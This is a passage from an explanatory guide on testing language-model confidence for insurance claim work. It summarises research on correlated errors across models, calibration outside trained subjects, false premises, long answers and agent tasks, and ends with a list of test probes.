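Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their responses to open-ended prompts compressed together, a sign of shared patterns in the text. On ten unrelated benchmarks, errors overlapped beyond chance about half as much in the most dissimilar pairs as in the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167 on a chance-corrected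 scale). How much the responses differed in meaning had almost no bearing on this overlap. The insurer can measure the overlap more directly by running candidate models on its graded claims and counting how many of the 12 errors each one repeats.

Comparing answers across models doesn't have to take more answers than sampling one model repeatedly. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. Measuring how similar the first model's answers were to the other models' raised the average AUROC on all ten datasets, by up to 0.15. These were ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the gain may be smaller for stronger models that share more errors.

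Outside evidence can also help reveal wrong answers. *Unanimously Wrong* describes a test in which the model was shown retrieved documents that argued against its unanimous answer, then asked again. The model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones. At rates of 20% and 4%, this test would flag about two of the insurer's 12 errors and three of its 68 right answers. Merely telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers.

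### Unfamiliar subjects and obscure facts

Training can make confidence scores more accurate on the subjects it covers and less accurate elsewhere. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models with a correctness reward on HotpotQA and calculated confidence from the semantic entropy of sampled answers. For their Llama model, the ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257 on HotpotQA. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions the training didn't cover, it rose from 0.119 to 0.169 while accuracy stayed at 45%. Across the three models, the ECE rose in seven of nine comparisons outside HotpotQA, though some of the increases were tiny. Damani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in stated confidence.

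When Yu and colleagues also rewarded right responses for agreeing with the rest of their group and wrong ones for disagreeing, the Llama model's ECE on NQ-Open was 0.110. Users of a finished model can't change its reward, but they can break their test results down by subject. If accuracy drops in a subject but mean confidence doesn't, that is a warning sign.

Agreement between a model's own answers can miss errors about obscure facts, even within a familiar subject. On SimpleQA, Hamidieh and colleagues found that this agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where chance is 0.5. Adding a comparison with other models' answers raised these to 0.70 and 0.58.

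*The Future of Facts* (2026) includes winning lottery numbers as an extreme case. The Gemini 3 models could recall almost none from before 2010. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer, while the others gave wrong numbers. Checking whether repeated answers agree might expose a guessed lottery number, because the guesses can vary so widely. It is less likely to expose a wrong prizewinner when the model gives the same famous name every time. A tester can compare well-known items with obscure ones of the same type to check that confidence falls along with accuracy. This check matters most for a model that seldom says "I don't know".

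### False premises and missing information

Suppose a clerk asks a model which exclusion an insurer applied to a claim that the insurer paid in full. Ten samples may all name the flood exclusion. Their agreement shows that the model prefers this answer to other exclusions, but it isn't evidence that any exclusion applied. A confidence rating misses the same error if the model rates its choice of exclusion without questioning whether there was one.

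Different models sometimes make the same errors in medicine and science. One *ClinEdge* case described a benign condition, but six of seven systems ordered the same tests for serious disease. In *LLMs as a Jury*, all four models made the same assumption about how to count a machine's turns while it sped up, and got 2,500 revolutions when the reference answer was 3,536. When a question leaves room for an assumption, every sample may make the same one.

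The best check is a pair of questions that differ in one fact. The tester takes a damage claim with a known answer, removes the date or adds a false premise, and compares the model's replies to the two versions. The model should ask for the missing date or object to the false premise. If it answers both versions with the same confidence, the confidence score doesn't reflect the defect.

### Several acceptable answers

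Answers can also differ without being wrong. Two good summaries of an accident report may share few sentences, and two clerks may choose different payments that the policy allows. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models worked best on tasks with one correct answer that all the models would phrase alike, and worst on XSum, a summarisation test that allows more than one good answer.

Samples can also agree when the question is ambiguous. Nan and colleagues used conflicting samples to diagnose unclear questions, but analysed only questions whose samples disagreed strongly. Their method therefore excludes an ambiguous question if all ten samples are based on the same reading of it. They also note that a question people label ambiguous may not be ambiguous to a model.

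To tell harmless disagreement from ignorance, the tester needs a list of acceptable answers for each question instead of a single reference answer. If samples disagree but nearly all of them are on the list, agreement is low because the question has several acceptable answers. For an ambiguous question, the tester can check whether clarifying it raises agreement, as Nan and colleagues did.

### Long answers

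A long answer can be partly right, so a single confidence score for it has no clear meaning. If a report contains 20 statements, each with a 95% chance of being true, it contains one false statement on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is only 36%. When a model states 95% confidence, the figure may apply to a typical statement while the reader takes it to apply to the whole report.

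Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the rest of the response. In one *ClinEdge* case, all seven systems chose the correct option, but three of them had misread the image. Scoring only the chosen option gave a pass rate of 100%, while scoring the whole response gave 57%.

A tester can split each report into statements, grade them separately and ask the model for its confidence in each. The tester can also measure agreement for each statement by counting how many of the other samples support it. Agreement can still mislead, because a false statement can appear in every sample and a true detail in only one. The warning sign is a report that gets a high score overall but contains false statements that matter to the decision.

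### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching records or sending a payment. Processing an insurance claim might take 20 actions. If each has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the agent gets every action right 67% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since an agent that opens the wrong customer's file may then carry out every later step correctly on the wrong data. Its confidence in those later steps would be justified, but the insurer couldn't use it to detect the mistake.

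Agreement is also harder to define for agents. Two runs can reach the same result through different actions, or end with the same message but leave the records in different states. The insurer can't pay a real claim ten times to see whether the payments match, so repeated runs need a copy of the system. Tieman and Markou suggest that instructions, memory and tools, as well as the model, affect whether agents fail together, but they tested only question answering.

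The most useful test compares the agent's final message with the records it changed. If the agent reports success but the payment is missing, it has clearly failed, whatever confidence it stated. The insurer should also ask the agent for its confidence before each action that is hard to undo, because a single rating at the end comes too late to stop a payment.

### Doubt that comes from the prompt

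The opposite error is low confidence in answers that the model reliably gets right. Odd prompts, heavy rewording and high temperatures can all make sampled answers differ on questions the model otherwise answers correctly. On a hard test, this added noise can look like an improvement because it lowers confidence that was too high.

Testers can use easy questions to check whether a strange prompt lowers agreement without lowering accuracy. Suppose that under a plain prompt a model's majority answers are 99% right, with an average agreement of 99%. Under the strange prompt they are still 99% right, but agreement falls to 85%. The strange prompt has created 14 points of underconfidence. If accuracy falls too, the prompt has also made the answers worse. The tester should choose the easy questions in advance, because picking those that the model got right under the plain prompt would favour that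 prompt.

Ordinary changes to a prompt may have little effect on a strong reasoning model's answers. Ku tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions using a bare question, an expert persona with detailed instructions, and a demand for the letter alone, and its accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%. Shuffling the options changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five questions, but for two small distilled models it changed the result on 25% to 30% of them. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions for GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't a reasoning model, and its majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. Changed answers may reflect real guessing on questions that hard, but they would be noise on easy ones.

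Cox and colleagues show how to separate the variation due to wording from the variation due to sampling:

total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages

If the model recommends payment in 95% of samples under one wording and 5% under another, the total variance is 0.25. Sampling contributes 0.0475 of this, and the wording contributes 0.2025, or 81%. Cox and colleagues apply the same formula to embeddings of free-form answers. If wording accounts for a large share of the variance on easy questions, the tester should fix the prompt before trusting low agreement as a warning. The tester can also use easy questions to check the temperature setting, where the provider lets users change it.

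### Probes to add to the test

The insurer should score these probes separately from its random sample of claims, because mixing them in would distort the calibration figures. Thirty examples of each are enough for a first look, since a failure that affects one in ten such cases has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30.

- For unanimous errors, take the claims on which all samples agreed, have a clerk grade them, and run a second model on the ones that were wrong.
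- For unfamiliar subjects, include types of claim that the insurer rarely handles, with at least 30 from each type.
- For obscure facts, ask about a common policy and a rarely sold one in the same words.
- For false premises and missing information, pair a sound claim with a copy that refers to a nonexistent clause or lacks a necessary date.
- For questions with several acceptable answers, include claims where the policy allows a range of payments, and list the whole range in the answer key.
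- For long answers, use reports in which a clerk has marked every statement true or false.
- For agent tasks, run complete claims in a copy of the system and have a program check the final records.
- For artificial doubt, use simple claims that clerks never dispute, and run them with both the plain prompt and the altered one.
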